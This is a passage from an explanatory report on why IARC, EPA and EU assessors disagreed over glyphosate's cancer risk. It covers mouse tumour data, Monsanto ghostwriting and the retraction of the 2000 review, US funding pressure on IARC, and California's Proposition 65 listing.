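Academic journals may prefer positive results, so academics may have left negative tests unpublished, and companies may have withheld positive ones. Nobody knows how many of either there are. Benbrook also found that in company studies, researchers often reported an effect and then called the test negative, because the dose was excessive, the chemical was killing the cells anyway, or the animals had received it in a way that people would not. These reasons are often scientifically legitimate, but they give the person writing the report a lot of discretion.

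EPA and the EU assessors accepted much of this reasoning. EPA saw no convincing evidence that glyphosate taken by mouth causes mutations in living animals. Tarazona and colleagues point out that the positive tests of pure glyphosate in mammals that IARC cited all used injections into the abdomen, at about 300 milligrams per kilogram. They think general poisoning of cells could explain those results, and they criticise IARC for not discussing this. This is a good objection to the "strong" rating, but it does not address the tests on human cells.

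Benbrook found that EPA cited only 51 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables, and that 24 of those 51 concerned formulations, to which EPA gave little weight. The omission is less serious than it sounds, because 64 of the 118 tests did not use mammals or mammalian cells, and EPA cited 40 of the 54 that did. The most important gap was in studies of exposed people. IARC's tables had three such studies covering five populations, with signs of genetic damage in four. EPA listed only one of the three studies, in an appendix.

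Nearly all the long-term feeding studies came from companies, so the split between company and published research doesn't explain the disagreement over cancer in animals. IARC worked from summaries that EPA and JMPR had made public. The EU assessors had the full reports and five more studies, two in mice and three in rats. They rejected one further mouse study because of a likely viral infection and one rat study because its report did not identify the batch or purity of the chemical.

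### Pure glyphosate and formulations

IARC evaluated glyphosate and its formulations together, while EPA and the European agencies concentrated on pure glyphosate. In 2016 EPA said it was still investigating the hypothesis that formulations are more toxic than glyphosate alone.

Benbrook considers the choice of substance, pure glyphosate or formulations, one of the three main reasons for the disagreement. He has good evidence that formulations are more potent. In one experiment, a Roundup product damaged DNA in human white blood cells at 5 micromoles per litre, while pure glyphosate did so only at 250. But his counts suggest that the choice of substance mattered less than the source of the tests. Among published tests, 67% were positive for pure glyphosate and 75% for formulations. That difference is much smaller than the one between published and company tests.

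Tarazona and colleagues use the same evidence to argue against IARC. They reason that if a formulation damages cells and its active ingredient alone does not, the active ingredient probably isn't responsible. Polyethoxylated tallowamines, a group of surfactants, kill cells at concentrations several orders of magnitude lower than glyphosate does. A regulator can ban or limit such an ingredient separately, so it needs to know which chemical causes the damage.

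That approach makes sense for regulation, but every user sprays a mixture, and Benbrook notes that neither EPA nor EFSA had a well-designed two-year feeding study of one. The Ramazzini Institute's rat study, published in 2025, was the first large attempt to provide such a study.

The difference between pure glyphosate and its formulations can't have decided the classification, because IARC's grades for the animal and mechanistic evidence both applied to pure glyphosate. The human studies concerned formulations, but EPA and EFSA reviewed those studies too.

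### Which exposures counted

According to Benbrook, EPA looked mainly at the general public's exposure through food, while IARC also considered people who spray glyphosate. Someone with a leaking backpack sprayer can have wet skin for hours, and a mechanic who repairs a blown hose can get a heavy dose in seconds. An editorial in the journal that published Benbrook's article took a similar view. FERN's *Untangling the cancer risks of glyphosate* quotes it as describing residues in food and exposure at work as "two different but interlinked scenarios", both relevant.

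Benbrook goes further and says that IARC would probably not have chosen Group 2A if it had limited its review as EPA and EFSA did. This is plausible only if those limits would have excluded the studies of farmers, because without those studies IARC would have had to grade the human evidence "inadequate" and could have put glyphosate in Group 2B. But neither agency excluded the farmer studies. Benbrook himself says EPA's report contains a detailed assessment of them, although he later writes that the agency "largely ignored" the human evidence.

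Exposure matters more for what regulators later told the public, since glyphosate in food could be of no concern even if IARC were right about the hazard. EFSA based its separate limit for people who spray glyphosate on studies of the pure chemical, which is a weakness.

### Rules for weighing tumours in mice

The disagreement over the animal evidence mattered most. If IARC had not graded that evidence "sufficient", glyphosate would have fallen in Group 2B under a strict reading of the agency's 2006 rules.

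The table shows how many male mice had each tumour in the four studies the EU accepted, from the control group to the highest dose. Each group had 48 to 51 mice. IARC had only the 1983 and 1993 studies.

| Study | Doses (mg per kg per day) | Kidney tumours | Malignant lymphoma | Haemangiosarcoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1983 | 0, 157, 814, 4,841 | 1, 0, 1, 3 | 2, 5, 4, 2 | 0, 0, 1, 0 |
| 1993 | 0, 100, 300, 1,000 | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 4, 2, 1, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 4 |
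| 1997 | 0, 165, 838, 4,348 | 0, 0, 0, 2 | 2, 2, 0, 6 | 0, 0, 0, 2 |
| 2009 | 0, 71, 234, 810 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 5 | 2, 1, 2, 1 |

IARC gave weight to the kidney tumours in the 1983 mouse study and the haemangiosarcomas in the 1993 one. The other studies weaken both findings. Four mice given 1,000 milligrams developed haemangiosarcoma in the 1993 study, but none did at nearly five times that dose in the 1983 study. Kidney tumours rose with dose in the 1983 and 1997 studies, at doses above 4,000 milligrams, but fell with dose in the 1993 study.

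In *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (2016), Christopher Portier and more than 90 other scientists argued that the EU's assessors had wrongly dismissed statistically significant trends because comparisons between individual dose groups and the controls were not significant. They also argued that the assessors had misused data on control animals from earlier studies. In their view, the evidence supported IARC's "probable" classification.

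Tarazona and colleagues replied a year later that a significant trend is only the start of an assessment. Under the GHS rules, they also asked whether the tumours recurred in similar studies, appeared in both sexes, exceeded the laboratory's usual rate and occurred at doses that did not poison the animals. They found the increases inconsistent and attributed them to chance or excessive toxicity. IARC's rules include consistency and historical controls but, according to Tarazona and colleagues, contain no instruction to discount tumours at toxic doses.

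Tarazona and colleagues' point about toxicity is persuasive for the 1983 and 1997 studies. Both used doses more than four times the 1,000 milligrams that international guidelines recommend as a maximum, and the mice gained less weight and showed other ill effects. The point doesn't hold for the 1993 and 2009 studies, because their own summary lists only an equivocal change in the thymus at the top dose in 1993 and no adverse effects in 2009. They dismissed the tumours in those studies for other reasons. The 1993 haemangiosarcomas fell within the laboratory's historical range, and the 2009 lymphomas did not match the results of other studies at similar doses.

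Lymphoma is where the EU's case is weakest. Tarazona and colleagues report that the increase in 2009 was not significant when they compared the high-dose group with the controls, while Portier found that it was. The choice between a one-sided and a two-sided test is enough to explain the difference. If glyphosate had no effect, the probability that all five lymphomas in those two groups would fall in the high-dose group is:

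$$\frac{51 \times 50 \times 49 \times 48 \times 47}{102 \times 101 \times 100 \times 99 \times 98} \approx 0.028$$

A one-sided test, which checks only for an increase, gives a p-value of 0.028, below the usual threshold of 0.05. A two-sided test also counts the opposite result, with all five cases in the controls, and gives 0.056. A one-sided test is reasonable when the question is whether a chemical causes cancer, but the evidence is almost equally strong either way. Neither agency should have given much weight to whether the p-value was above or below 0.05.

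In the four studies combined, lymphoma affected 19 of 200 mice at the highest doses and 8 of 199 controls. If glyphosate had no effect, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur about once in 40 times. This calculation is crude, because the highest doses ranged from 810 to 4,841 milligrams and lymphoma is only one of several tumours that someone could have picked out. It is still a reason to doubt that the four studies together provide no evidence of an effect, even though none had a significant result in this comparison on its own.

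It is therefore unclear whether IARC would have chosen a lower classification if it had had access to the company studies. The two extra mouse studies would have weakened its case on kidney tumours and haemangiosarcoma but strengthened it on lymphoma. A working group with all four mouse studies could have kept "sufficient" for different reasons or chosen "limited", which the mixed results support better.

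### The same human studies, a different grade

EFSA re-examined the studies that led IARC to grade the human evidence "limited". Most experts at its 2015 meeting called the evidence "very limited" and insufficient for classification. They thought the case-control studies had too few exposed patients and inconsistent results, and gave more weight to the American cohort, which found no association.

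"Very limited" is not a grade in either system, and Portier and his co-authors complained that EFSA had used it to dismiss the association without a clear explanation. The wording mattered because the EU can classify a substance as a suspected carcinogen, a category below known and presumed carcinogens, on limited evidence from human studies. If EFSA's experts had accepted IARC's grade of "limited", they would have needed a much fuller argument for not classifying glyphosate.

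Tarazona and colleagues suggest that IARC found the human association credible mainly because it had already decided that glyphosate causes cancer in animals and damages DNA. That may describe how some experts thought, but IARC's rules require them to grade human evidence separately from the animal and mechanistic evidence. The explanation fits the EU assessment better, because it used animal and laboratory evidence to conclude that the human association lacked biological plausibility.

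On this point the larger cohort analyses published since 2015 mostly favour EFSA.

### EPA's advisers and the Ninth Circuit

In December 2016 EPA asked its Scientific Advisory Panel, a group of outside scientists, to review the draft in which it had called glyphosate "not likely" to cause cancer. Some members agreed with EPA, while others thought that under EPA's guidelines glyphosate belonged two categories higher, in "suggestive evidence of carcinogenic potential".

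In its March 2017 report, the panel also found that EPA did not appear to have followed its own guidelines on statistical tests and historical controls. Under those guidelines, a significant result in either a trend test or a comparison with controls is enough to reject chance as the explanation. EPA had discounted trends when the comparison with controls was not significant, much as the EU assessors had. EPA revised its paper that December but kept its conclusion.

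The National Agricultural Law Center's *Ninth Circuit orders EPA to revisit conclusion* explains that EPA affirmed its human-health assessment in a 2020 interim decision, relying on what the courts call the Cancer Paper. Rural Coalition and the Natural Resources Defense Council each led a group of petitioners that asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to review the decision. Rural Coalition's petition challenged the cancer finding.

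On 17 June 2022, in *NRDC v. EPA*, the Ninth Circuit held that substantial evidence did not support EPA's conclusion that glyphosate was "not likely to be carcinogenic", and it set aside the human-health part of the decision. The judges found a contradiction in EPA's analysis. The Cancer Paper stated that the data did not allow a conclusion about glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, yet EPA chose the category for substances that raise no concern. Drawing on criticisms from EPA's scientific advisory panel, the judges also found that the agency had discounted animal tumours in ways its guidelines did not support. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Scrap 'Flawed' Health Portion of EPA Glyphosate Approval* (2022) reports that they called the agency's reasoning "flawed".

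The judges ruled that EPA had not justified its answer, not that glyphosate causes cancer. They left open whether a better argument could support the same answer. In one respect the ruling damages EPA more than IARC's disagreement does, because the judges held the agency to its own rules. EPA could not decide whether glyphosate was linked to the main cancer in dispute, so "suggestive evidence" or "inadequate information" would have been easier to defend.

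Roundup stayed on sale because the interim decision was a step in reviewing registrations that already existed. EPA withdrew the rest of the decision in September 2022 but said that its scientific findings, including the one on cancer, had not changed.

### EPA's review in 2026

EPA is now writing a new human-health risk assessment, under pressure from several directions. Scientists from universities and government agencies met in Seattle on 25 and 26 March 2026 and declared the evidence of harm "so strong that no additional delays in regulation of glyphosate can be justified". The New Lede's *Scientists call for urgent action on glyphosate, citing strong links to cancer* reports that they want regulators to limit glyphosate, or ban it where the law requires. They also want independent laboratories to test pesticides at the industry's expense. Lianne Sheppard of the University of Washington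 organised the meeting. She had served on EPA's 2016 panel and co-written the meta-analysis that found a 41% increase in risk.

Portier also attended and said the evidence had become stronger since 2015. The Ramazzini study's new findings support that claim for animals, but the cohort results make it doubtful for people. The group planned to publish its full reasoning in a journal later in the year. Until it does, the statement is mainly evidence of what these concerned experts believe.

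Bayer responded that no health regulator had ever found that glyphosate threatens human health. EPA's 1985 classification is close to an exception.

On 25 August EPA published the results of a search for research since 2017 on glyphosate and health and asked the public what it had missed. The National Law Review (2026) commented that the agency was unlikely to change its conclusions much unless the search turned up strong new studies supporting a risk.

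Four weeks later, on 22 September, EPA signed an agreement with the Department of Health and Human Services to share data and identify research gaps. A joint working group includes scientists from NIEHS, the National Cancer Institute and the Food and Drug Administration, but the agreement gives the health department no vote. According to a later article in the National Law Review (2026), EPA keeps sole authority over registration and will decide how much weight to give the department's work, and new research may come too late for the assessment.

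According to the same article, the assessment will cover formulations and exposure at work as well as food. If it does so thoroughly, it will remove two of the three differences that Benbrook identified between EPA and IARC. The third, the weight given to company studies, may be harder to settle. EPA told *The Defender* that it would screen the November NIEHS reviews, which found a positive association with blood cancers, by the same criteria as other published work.

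The release date for EPA's assessment has slipped, or at least become less clear. In August and September, EPA indicated that it would release the assessment in late 2026 and hold a public webinar early in 2027. But Neeley (2026), in *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*, reported on 24 September that EPA expected to finish early in 2027, and *NIH Researchers Link Glyphosate to Non-Hodgkin Lymphoma, Leukemia* gave the same date on 23 November, the last day for public comments. EPA had not published the assessment by then. If EPA again chooses "not likely", it will need to explain why the trends in mice do not count under its own guidelines, and how it can rule out a hazard if it still cannot reach a conclusion about non-Hodgkin lymphoma.

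## Whose science was independent

Scientists can honestly disagree about mouse tumours, but each side in the glyphosate dispute has also accused the other of bad faith. Monsanto's critics say the company wrote or paid for research that cleared its product. IARC's critics say the agency ignored inconvenient data and listened to someone who later profited from its finding. Both sides claim to have the independent scientists, and they use "independent" in at least three senses.

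Assessors are financially independent if nobody with a stake in their conclusions pays them, and politically independent if no government can punish or reward them for those conclusions. Their evidence is independent if it comes from someone other than the maker of the product under review.

Hardly anyone in this dispute has all three kinds of independence. IARC's voting experts receive no payment, according to *Independent, rigorous, vilified*, a defence of the agency from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. Governments finance the agency itself, however. EPA and the European agencies relied heavily on company studies. IARC also relied on them in one important respect, because companies had produced both of the mouse studies behind its "sufficient" grade. Relying on a company's data therefore doesn't guarantee an answer that favours the company, but it does give the company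 influence over what outsiders can read.

A financial interest changes how much a conclusion is worth to someone who has to take it on trust. Suppose a review declares a chemical safe. A reader should multiply the odds that it is safe by:

$$\frac{P(\text{favourable review} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{favourable review} \mid \text{not safe})}$$

In an invented example, a careful, disinterested reviewer might write a favourable review 90% of the time if a chemical is safe and 30% of the time if it isn't, so a favourable review triples the odds that the chemical is safe. If the manufacturer would get a favourable review published almost regardless of safety, the figures might be 99% and 95%, and the review raises the odds by only about 4%. Learning of the manufacturer's role therefore removes a reason for reassurance, but it isn't evidence that the chemical is dangerous. It also matters much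 less to someone who can examine the underlying studies.

### The Monsanto documents and the review of 2000

In early 2017 an American court began releasing internal Monsanto documents from the Roundup lawsuits. One of the most damaging was an email from February 2015, a month before the IARC meeting, in which a Monsanto employee discussed how to produce a new review of glyphosate cheaply. California Insider's *Journal Retracts Paper Often Cited in Saying Roundup Ingredient Glyphosate Is Safe* quotes the email. The employee suggested hiring outside experts for only some subjects and ghost-writing other sections. The experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee added that the company had handled "Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000" the same way.

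In April 2000, *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published a review of Roundup's safety by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro. It concluded that the herbicide posed no health risk to people, and researchers and regulators cited it widely. The article thanked Monsanto scientists for their support but did not name any of them as an author.

The journal retracted the article more than eight years after the court documents began to appear. *Influential study on glyphosate safety retracted 25 years after publication* dates the notice to Friday 28 November 2025, and the news spread in the first week of December. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that the documents revealed that Monsanto employees wrote the article. The journal was more cautious in the passages of the notice that the nutrition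 scholar Marion Nestle (2026) quotes, saying that it could not tell which parts the employees had written or how far they had shaped the conclusions. It added that the authors might have received money from Monsanto without disclosing it.

Those reasons concern trust, but two others bear on whether the review was right. U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns against the pesticide industry, reports in *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems* that the journal's co-editor, Martin van den Berg, wrote that the review relied "solely on unpublished studies from Monsanto". He also found that it ignored several other long-term studies available at the time. This omission of relevant cancer studies makes the review unreliable regardless of who wrote it.

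The retraction doesn't show that glyphosate causes cancer. Particle.news' *Journal Retracts 2000 Glyphosate Safety Review Over Undisclosed Monsanto Role* notes that the journal acted on publication ethics guidance, not on a new view of the cancer risk. The review summarized experiments, and regulators have the original reports. EPA says that it has considered more than 6,000 studies and that its forthcoming assessment will not rely on the retracted article, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). The retraction therefore matters less for EPA's conclusion than for readers, including other scientists, who had treated the review as an independent opinion.

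Some toxicologists want the journal to reinstate the review, as Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) argued in a July guest editorial, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. Even if they are right that retraction was too severe, the question of who drafted the review would remain.

### The expert panels of 2016

After IARC's finding, Monsanto paid for four panels of outside scientists to review the same evidence. Their papers appeared in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology* in 2016 and concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer. The title of the main paper called the panels "independent". Gary Williams, the first author of the 2000 review, was also among the authors.

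The journal later attached "expressions of concern," formal warnings that stop short of retraction, to articles that Williams had co-written. California Insider reports that it did so because the authors had not fully disclosed the part that Monsanto's employees and contractors had played in writing them.

The panels may still have been right, since EPA and the European agencies reached the same conclusion. But the panels' papers don't count as separate confirmation, because Monsanto paid for them and contributed to the text. Anyone who treats the 2000 review, the 2016 papers and a regulator's opinion as three independent findings is partly counting the company's view more than once.

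Monsanto also worked through the press and the courts. According to IARC (2018), a briefing for the agency's governing bodies, *Forbes* removed a March 2015 article attacking IARC and dropped its author after *The New York Times* revealed that Monsanto had ghost-written it. IARC (2017) pointed out that another critic, Tarone, acknowledged in his article on the classification that he had been paid to consult with a lawyer for Monsanto. *Le Monde* reports that Monsanto's law firm sent the same letter to every non-American member of the glyphosate panel. These episodes show that Monsanto wanted to discredit the finding, but any company in its position would want that whether the finding was true or false.

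### What the meeting's chair knew

The most substantial charge against IARC concerns Aaron Blair, the epidemiologist who chaired the March 2015 meeting. Blair was a principal investigator of the Agricultural Health Study, a large American cohort of pesticide users. Monsanto's lawyers questioned him under oath in March 2017 and obtained draft papers containing newer results from the cohort. Reuters reported on the drafts that June. Critics alleged that IARC had withheld results that would have led to a different classification.

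IARC replied that its rules bar Working Groups from using unpublished data, so the experts could not have considered the drafts. The experts did use the cohort's published results, which showed no association with non-Hodgkin lymphoma, but decided these did not outweigh the positive studies. Wild (2018), a letter to Congress from IARC's director Christopher Wild, adds that Blair stood by the classification. After nearly four hours of questions from Monsanto's lawyers, he answered "No" when another lawyer asked whether anything the company's lawyers had shown him had changed his opinions on glyphosate and lymphoma.

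This is a good defence of the procedure. The same rule kept out unpublished company studies, and an exception for a draft the chair happened to know about would have been arbitrary. But the defence doesn't explain why the researchers had not published the newer glyphosate results by 2015, and we can't tell from Blair's answer what the other members would have thought of them.

It is possible to estimate how much the data might have mattered. The experts' combined relative risk of 1.3 (1.03 to 1.65) used the cohort's early estimate of 1.1 (0.7 to 1.9). Replacing it with the 2018 estimate for the heaviest users, 0.87 (0.64 to 1.20), and weighting the studies by their precision gives:

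$$RR_{\text{combined}} \approx 1.13 \quad (0.92 \text{ to } 1.38)$$

The calculation is rough, and it uses the published results instead of the drafts that Blair had seen. "Limited" evidence doesn't require a statistically significant result. But an association this weak would have made it easier to defend calling the evidence "inadequate" and placing glyphosate in Group 2B.

Wild called it "inappropriate to speculate" about how one new study would change the experts' opinion. That is reasonable for the agency, which cannot speak for a disbanded panel, but readers who want to know whether the classification is correct have to ask how the study would affect it. The rule that keeps IARC from depending on a company's private data also excluded newer results from a study run by government scientists. The charge that IARC left out these results bears on whether the finding is correct more than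 any other charge against the agency, but it does not show misconduct.

### Changes to the draft

In October 2017 Reuters compared part of a draft of the glyphosate Monograph with the final text and reported that IARC had edited out "non-carcinogenic" findings. IARC says Reuters obtained the draft from Monsanto.

According to the agency, most of the changes to the draft concerned one review article co-written by a Monsanto scientist. The Working Group found that the article lacked the detail needed for an independent evaluation, so it rewrote the text. IARC's staff do not draft or revise the text. By this account, the changes were the ordinary result of a meeting held to debate drafts.

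Outsiders can't fully check that account, because IARC keeps drafts and deliberations confidential and does not attribute changes to individual members. IARC argues that these practices protect members from pressure and that the US National Research Council and the joint pesticide panel JMPR do the same. After Reuters contacted 16 members about the draft, IARC (2017) reminded all parties not to intimidate scientists over their work for the agency. People can inspect the studies behind the decision, but they have to trust IARC on how the experts reached it.

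The best outside evidence on the procedure comes from Monsanto's observer, an academic scientist who had access to the drafts and sat through the discussions. Le Monde found in the released documents that he had written, "The meeting followed the IARC guidelines." He had no reason to flatter IARC, and in the same exchange he offered to help Monsanto write statements in response.

It is also unclear whether the deletions favoured a finding of cancer. The company studies that the experts left out included two that reported more lymphomas in male mice. A fuller version might have contained more of Monsanto's reassuring conclusions and more evidence against glyphosate. The dispute over the draft is mainly about trust, since anyone who doubts the edited text can check the tumour counts.

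### Christopher Portier's paid work

Christopher Portier, a statistician, reanalysed the rodent studies and led the scientists who wrote in IARC's defence. Soon after the 2015 meeting he became an expert for plaintiffs' lawyers in the United States at $450 an hour, according to Legal Newsline's *U.S. govt denounces WHO agency whose work fuels lawsuits*. The article wrongly calls him the "non-voting chair" of the glyphosate panel. Blair was the chair, and Portier attended as an invited specialist.

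IARC gave Portier that role because he had declared a conflict of interest, a part-time post with the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group. It published the declaration two months before the meeting. He could read the drafts and speak but had no part in the decision. IARC says it knew of no contract between him and lawyers in glyphosate cases at the time of the meeting. Wild also wrote that no participant, including the observer from Monsanto and the representative from EPA, had reported undue influence by Portier.

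Critics also suggest that he steered IARC towards glyphosate, because in April 2014 he chaired the group that recommended priorities for review. That would be an unlikely way to rig a single classification, since the group had 21 members from 13 countries and proposed more than 80 agents, and IARC's staff chose the five for the March 2015 meeting.

The absence of complaints supports IARC less than it may seem to, because invited specialists are allowed to persuade people in open discussion. The agency's rules also cover only the interests that participants have when they attend, not jobs they take later. An agreement not to work on related lawsuits for a set period would address this problem better than a declaration of interests can.

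Portier's fees affect how readers should treat what he wrote later, including his criticisms of the European agencies and the 2020 analysis that found support for IARC's grade. His overall judgement deserves little weight as an outside opinion, for the same reason that the 2016 panels' judgement does. But readers don't have to trust him on his calculations. Anyone can check his p-value for lymphoma in mice, for example, against counts that the EU's assessors also published. Readers should treat paid critics of IARC the same way, giving little weight to their overall judgement and checking their calculations.

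### Congress and IARC's money

On 1 November 2017 Lamar Smith, the Texas Republican who chaired the House science committee, and Andy Biggs, who chaired its environment subcommittee, raised the charges in letters to Wild and to the acting US health secretary. They cited "data deletion, manipulation, and potential conflicts of interest", according to extracts the committee published (House Science Committee, 2017). Wild answered on 20 November. On 8 December Smith and Biggs wrote again, with the committee's vice chairman Frank Lucas, and warned that the committee "may reconsider U.S. taxpayer funding" if IARC did not show transparency (Genetic Literacy Project, *US House science committee warns IARC it ‘may reconsider taxpayer funding’*).

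The congressmen wanted IARC to provide a witness for a hearing. Wild declined and invited them to visit him in Lyon, according to GMWatch's *IARC rebuts House committee criticisms about glyphosate cancer warning*. The hearing took place without him on 6 February 2018. In his opening statement (House Science Committee Republicans, 2018), Smith said that Wild had refused to attend because he "could not defend IARC's glyphosate findings". Smith also cited the EPA Scientific Advisory Panel's review of the agency's work, though some panel members had considered the evidence of cancer stronger than EPA did.

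Democrats used the hearing to attack industry instead. In *Opening Statement*, Bonamici (2018) said that companies' influence over chemical reviews had endangered the public for too long. Smith's point that EPA and EFSA disagreed with IARC was relevant to whether glyphosate causes cancer, but the rest of the argument was about whom to believe.

Courthouse News reported that Smith also accused the programme of bias against industry. IARC had answered a similar charge a few weeks earlier by pointing out that, of its 1,003 evaluations, 502 had ended in Group 3 ("not classifiable") and 120 in Group 1. That record counts against the claim that IARC finds cancer everywhere. IARC also argued that its classifications are cautious, since most later changes to them are upwards. This is less convincing, because new positive studies often prompt the second review.

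The money at stake was modest. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) had given IARC more than $48 million since 1985, including about $22 million for the Monographs. The Monographs received about $925,000 in 2017, and a committee aide told reporters that the threat applied only to that programme, according to Genetic Literacy Project. In June 2018 House appropriators, who control spending, drafted a bill that barred NIH from transferring money to IARC unless IARC became more transparent and made other reforms, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *Facing accusations that its cancer designations are politicized* (2018). That August the journalist Jordan Williams reported in *House committee defoliates NIH funding for WHO program* (2018) that the full Appropriations Committee had withheld the funding because of the glyphosate finding. A committee's bill is not yet law, and NIH was still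 working with IARC eight years later.

Other governments pressed IARC more usefully through its Governing Council, which in May 2017 encouraged the agency to agree a written procedure with the WHO for communicating about hazards and risks. IARC and JMPR had by then given the public apparently conflicting messages on glyphosate. IARC and the WHO were still refining the procedure in 2026.

The American threat became more serious in 2026, when the United States left the WHO. By 20 February it owed IARC €4.5 million, according to IARC's *Status of Collection of Assessed Contributions and CVCA from Participating States* (2026). About €1.7 million of this was its contribution for 2026, 6.6% of the total IARC had asked of its members. Many other countries had not yet paid for 2026 either. The remaining €2.8 million was overdue from earlier years, but Spain was also behind on older payments, so arrears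 alone do not prove a political decision.

In March it emerged that NIH was cutting its ties with IARC without announcing it publicly. Genetic Literacy Project's *U.S. defunding International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC)* (2026), which reprints part of a news report, says the decision would probably also end joint work with the National Cancer Institute and NIEHS. IARC published a case for US membership in April, and the United States still sent a delegation to IARC's Governing Council in May.

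In HHS's *Joint Statement on Preeminence of US Government Regulating Health Risks for Americans*, issued on 8 June, the US government accused IARC of blurring hazard and risk and of advancing "politicized narratives". It also wrongly claimed that IARC had equated red meat with tobacco; IARC puts tobacco in Group 1 and red meat in Group 2A. It did not announce a decision on membership or funding. CropLife America (2026), the pesticide makers' trade association, welcomed the statement.

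Political positions on glyphosate do not closely match financial interests. Legal Newsline notes that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary whose department issued the statement, helped win a large verdict against Monsanto in 2018. The same department includes NIEHS, whose November review was unfavourable to glyphosate. EPA also has reason to feel pressure, because it is reassessing glyphosate under a president who has ordered more domestic production of it.

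None of this has led IARC to change glyphosate's classification, and in 2025 it put atrazine in the same group. Lost funding may have more effect on how many agents IARC can review. In the *Director's Report* (2026), IARC's director told member states in March that the agency faced growing financial pressure and that the Monographs needed sustained investment.

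## What laws and governments did with the classification

IARC's findings have no legal force of their own, but a law can give them force by requiring officials to act on whatever IARC classifies as a carcinogen. Each new classification then changes what the law requires. For example, section 108140 of the California Health and Safety Code defines "human carcinogen" as any substance that IARC lists as one. A federal rule on chemical hazards at work also refers to the Monographs.

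Governments without such a law had to decide for themselves what to do about glyphosate. Some reviewed their policies in response to the classification. Elsewhere, campaigners and politicians used it to argue their side in existing disputes over pesticides. California's automatic adoption of the classification changed people's exposure less than some of the discretionary decisions did.

### How California came to list glyphosate

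California voters passed Proposition 65 in November 1986. It requires the state to publish, at least once a year, a list of chemicals "known to the state to cause cancer" or reproductive harm. Section 25249.8 of the California Health and Safety Code requires the list to include the substances identified in a section of the state's Labor Code, which covers substances "listed as human or animal carcinogens" by IARC.

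The California Code of Regulations' *Chemical Listings by Reference to California Labor Code Section 6382(b)(1)* requires the state to list everything in IARC's Group 1, and anything in Group 2A or 2B for which IARC graded the animal evidence "sufficient". The table applies this rule to the five pesticides that IARC evaluated in March 2015.

| Pesticide | IARC group | Animal evidence | Must California list it by this route? |
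|---|---|---|---|
| Glyphosate | 2A | Sufficient | Yes |
| Malathion | 2A | Sufficient | Yes |
| Diazinon | 2A | Limited | No |
| Parathion | 2B | Sufficient | Yes |
| Tetrachlorvinphos | 2B | Sufficient | Yes |

California's rule does not cover diazinon, although IARC put it in a higher group than parathion. The long argument over whether the human evidence on glyphosate was "limited" or "inadequate" therefore made no difference in California, because the tumours in mice would have put glyphosate on the list even in Group 2B.

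The Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment (OEHHA), the state agency that keeps the Proposition 65 list, gave notice on 4 September 2015 that it intended to add glyphosate. It received 9,183 relevant comments, according to OEHHA's *Glyphosate to be Listed under Proposition 65*. But the regulations let the agency consider only whether IARC had made a qualifying finding, and barred it from considering comments on IARC's science. OEHHA staff had assessed glyphosate in 1997 and 2007 and found it unlikely to pose a cancer hazard, but the agency couldn't take those assessments into account either.

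Monsanto sued in January 2016, arguing that a foreign body unaccountable to Californians should not decide what the state "knows" to cause cancer. The trial court dismissed the case, and the state added glyphosate to the list on 7 July 2017. The California Court of Appeal's *Monsanto Company v. Office of Environmental Health Hazard Assessment* (2018) upheld the dismissal the following April. The state's supreme court then declined to hear the case, according to *California Supreme Court Denies Hearing for Monsanto Challenge to Prop 65*, a press release from NRDC, one of the parties.

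Monsanto argued that California had unlawfully handed its lawmaking power to IARC. The state replied that it had delegated nothing, because IARC makes its findings independently of California law. The California Court of Appeal rejected that reply. It held that deciding a fact on which a law depends is a form of legislative power, so the law must give adequate direction and include safeguards against abuse. But it found no unlawful delegation, because the voters had already settled the basic policy of informing people about carcinogens. They had also meant to bypass state officials, who they believed had failed to protect them.

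### Who has to warn, and at what dose

A business with ten or more employees must give a "clear and reasonable" warning before it knowingly exposes anyone in California to a listed chemical. Each violation can cost up to $2,500 a day. Private citizens can also sue to enforce the duty, as the Ninth Circuit explained in *National Association of Wheat Growers v. Bonta* (2023). The attorney general must tell a would-be plaintiff if a case has no merit, but the plaintiff may still sue.

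The law exempts a business in three situations: when federal law preempts the warning, during the first twelve months after listing, and when the exposure poses "no significant risk". The third exemption depends on dose, which is not considered in the listing decision. A risk is not significant if lifetime exposure at that level would be expected to cause cancer in no more than one person in 100,000.

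OEHHA's *Glyphosate* puts this level at 1,100 micrograms a day for glyphosate. The calculation assumes that glyphosate causes cancer in people, although OEHHA had twice thought this unlikely. IARC does not make calculations of this kind.

The EU's acceptable daily intake for a 75-kilogram adult is 37.5 milligrams, 34 times this level. If the risk rises in proportion to dose, an adult who took in that amount every day would have a calculated extra cancer risk of about 34 in 100,000. The two figures measure different things, because the EU's limit is not based on cancer.

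Most diets contain less glyphosate than the Californian level, including the Dutch toddler's, estimated earlier at 0.18 milligrams a day. People who spray glyphosate can exceed the level on some days. The highest dose absorbed among the 48 American farmers in the study described earlier was about 0.3 milligrams, scaled to a body weight of 75 kilograms. The body absorbs only about a fifth of the glyphosate it swallows, so a person would have to swallow about 1.5 milligrams to absorb that much. But the Californian level assumes exposure every day for life, and few farmers spray that often.

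The exemption should have spared most food companies from having to warn, but they still feared lawsuits because the business has to prove that its product is below the level. Wheat growers, Monsanto and others sued in November 2017, arguing that they had to choose between printing a warning they thought was false and paying to defend themselves in court.

### EPA's refusal to approve the label

A federal judge blocked the warning requirement on 26 February 2018, more than four months before the twelve-month grace period ended. California has therefore never been able to enforce it for glyphosate.

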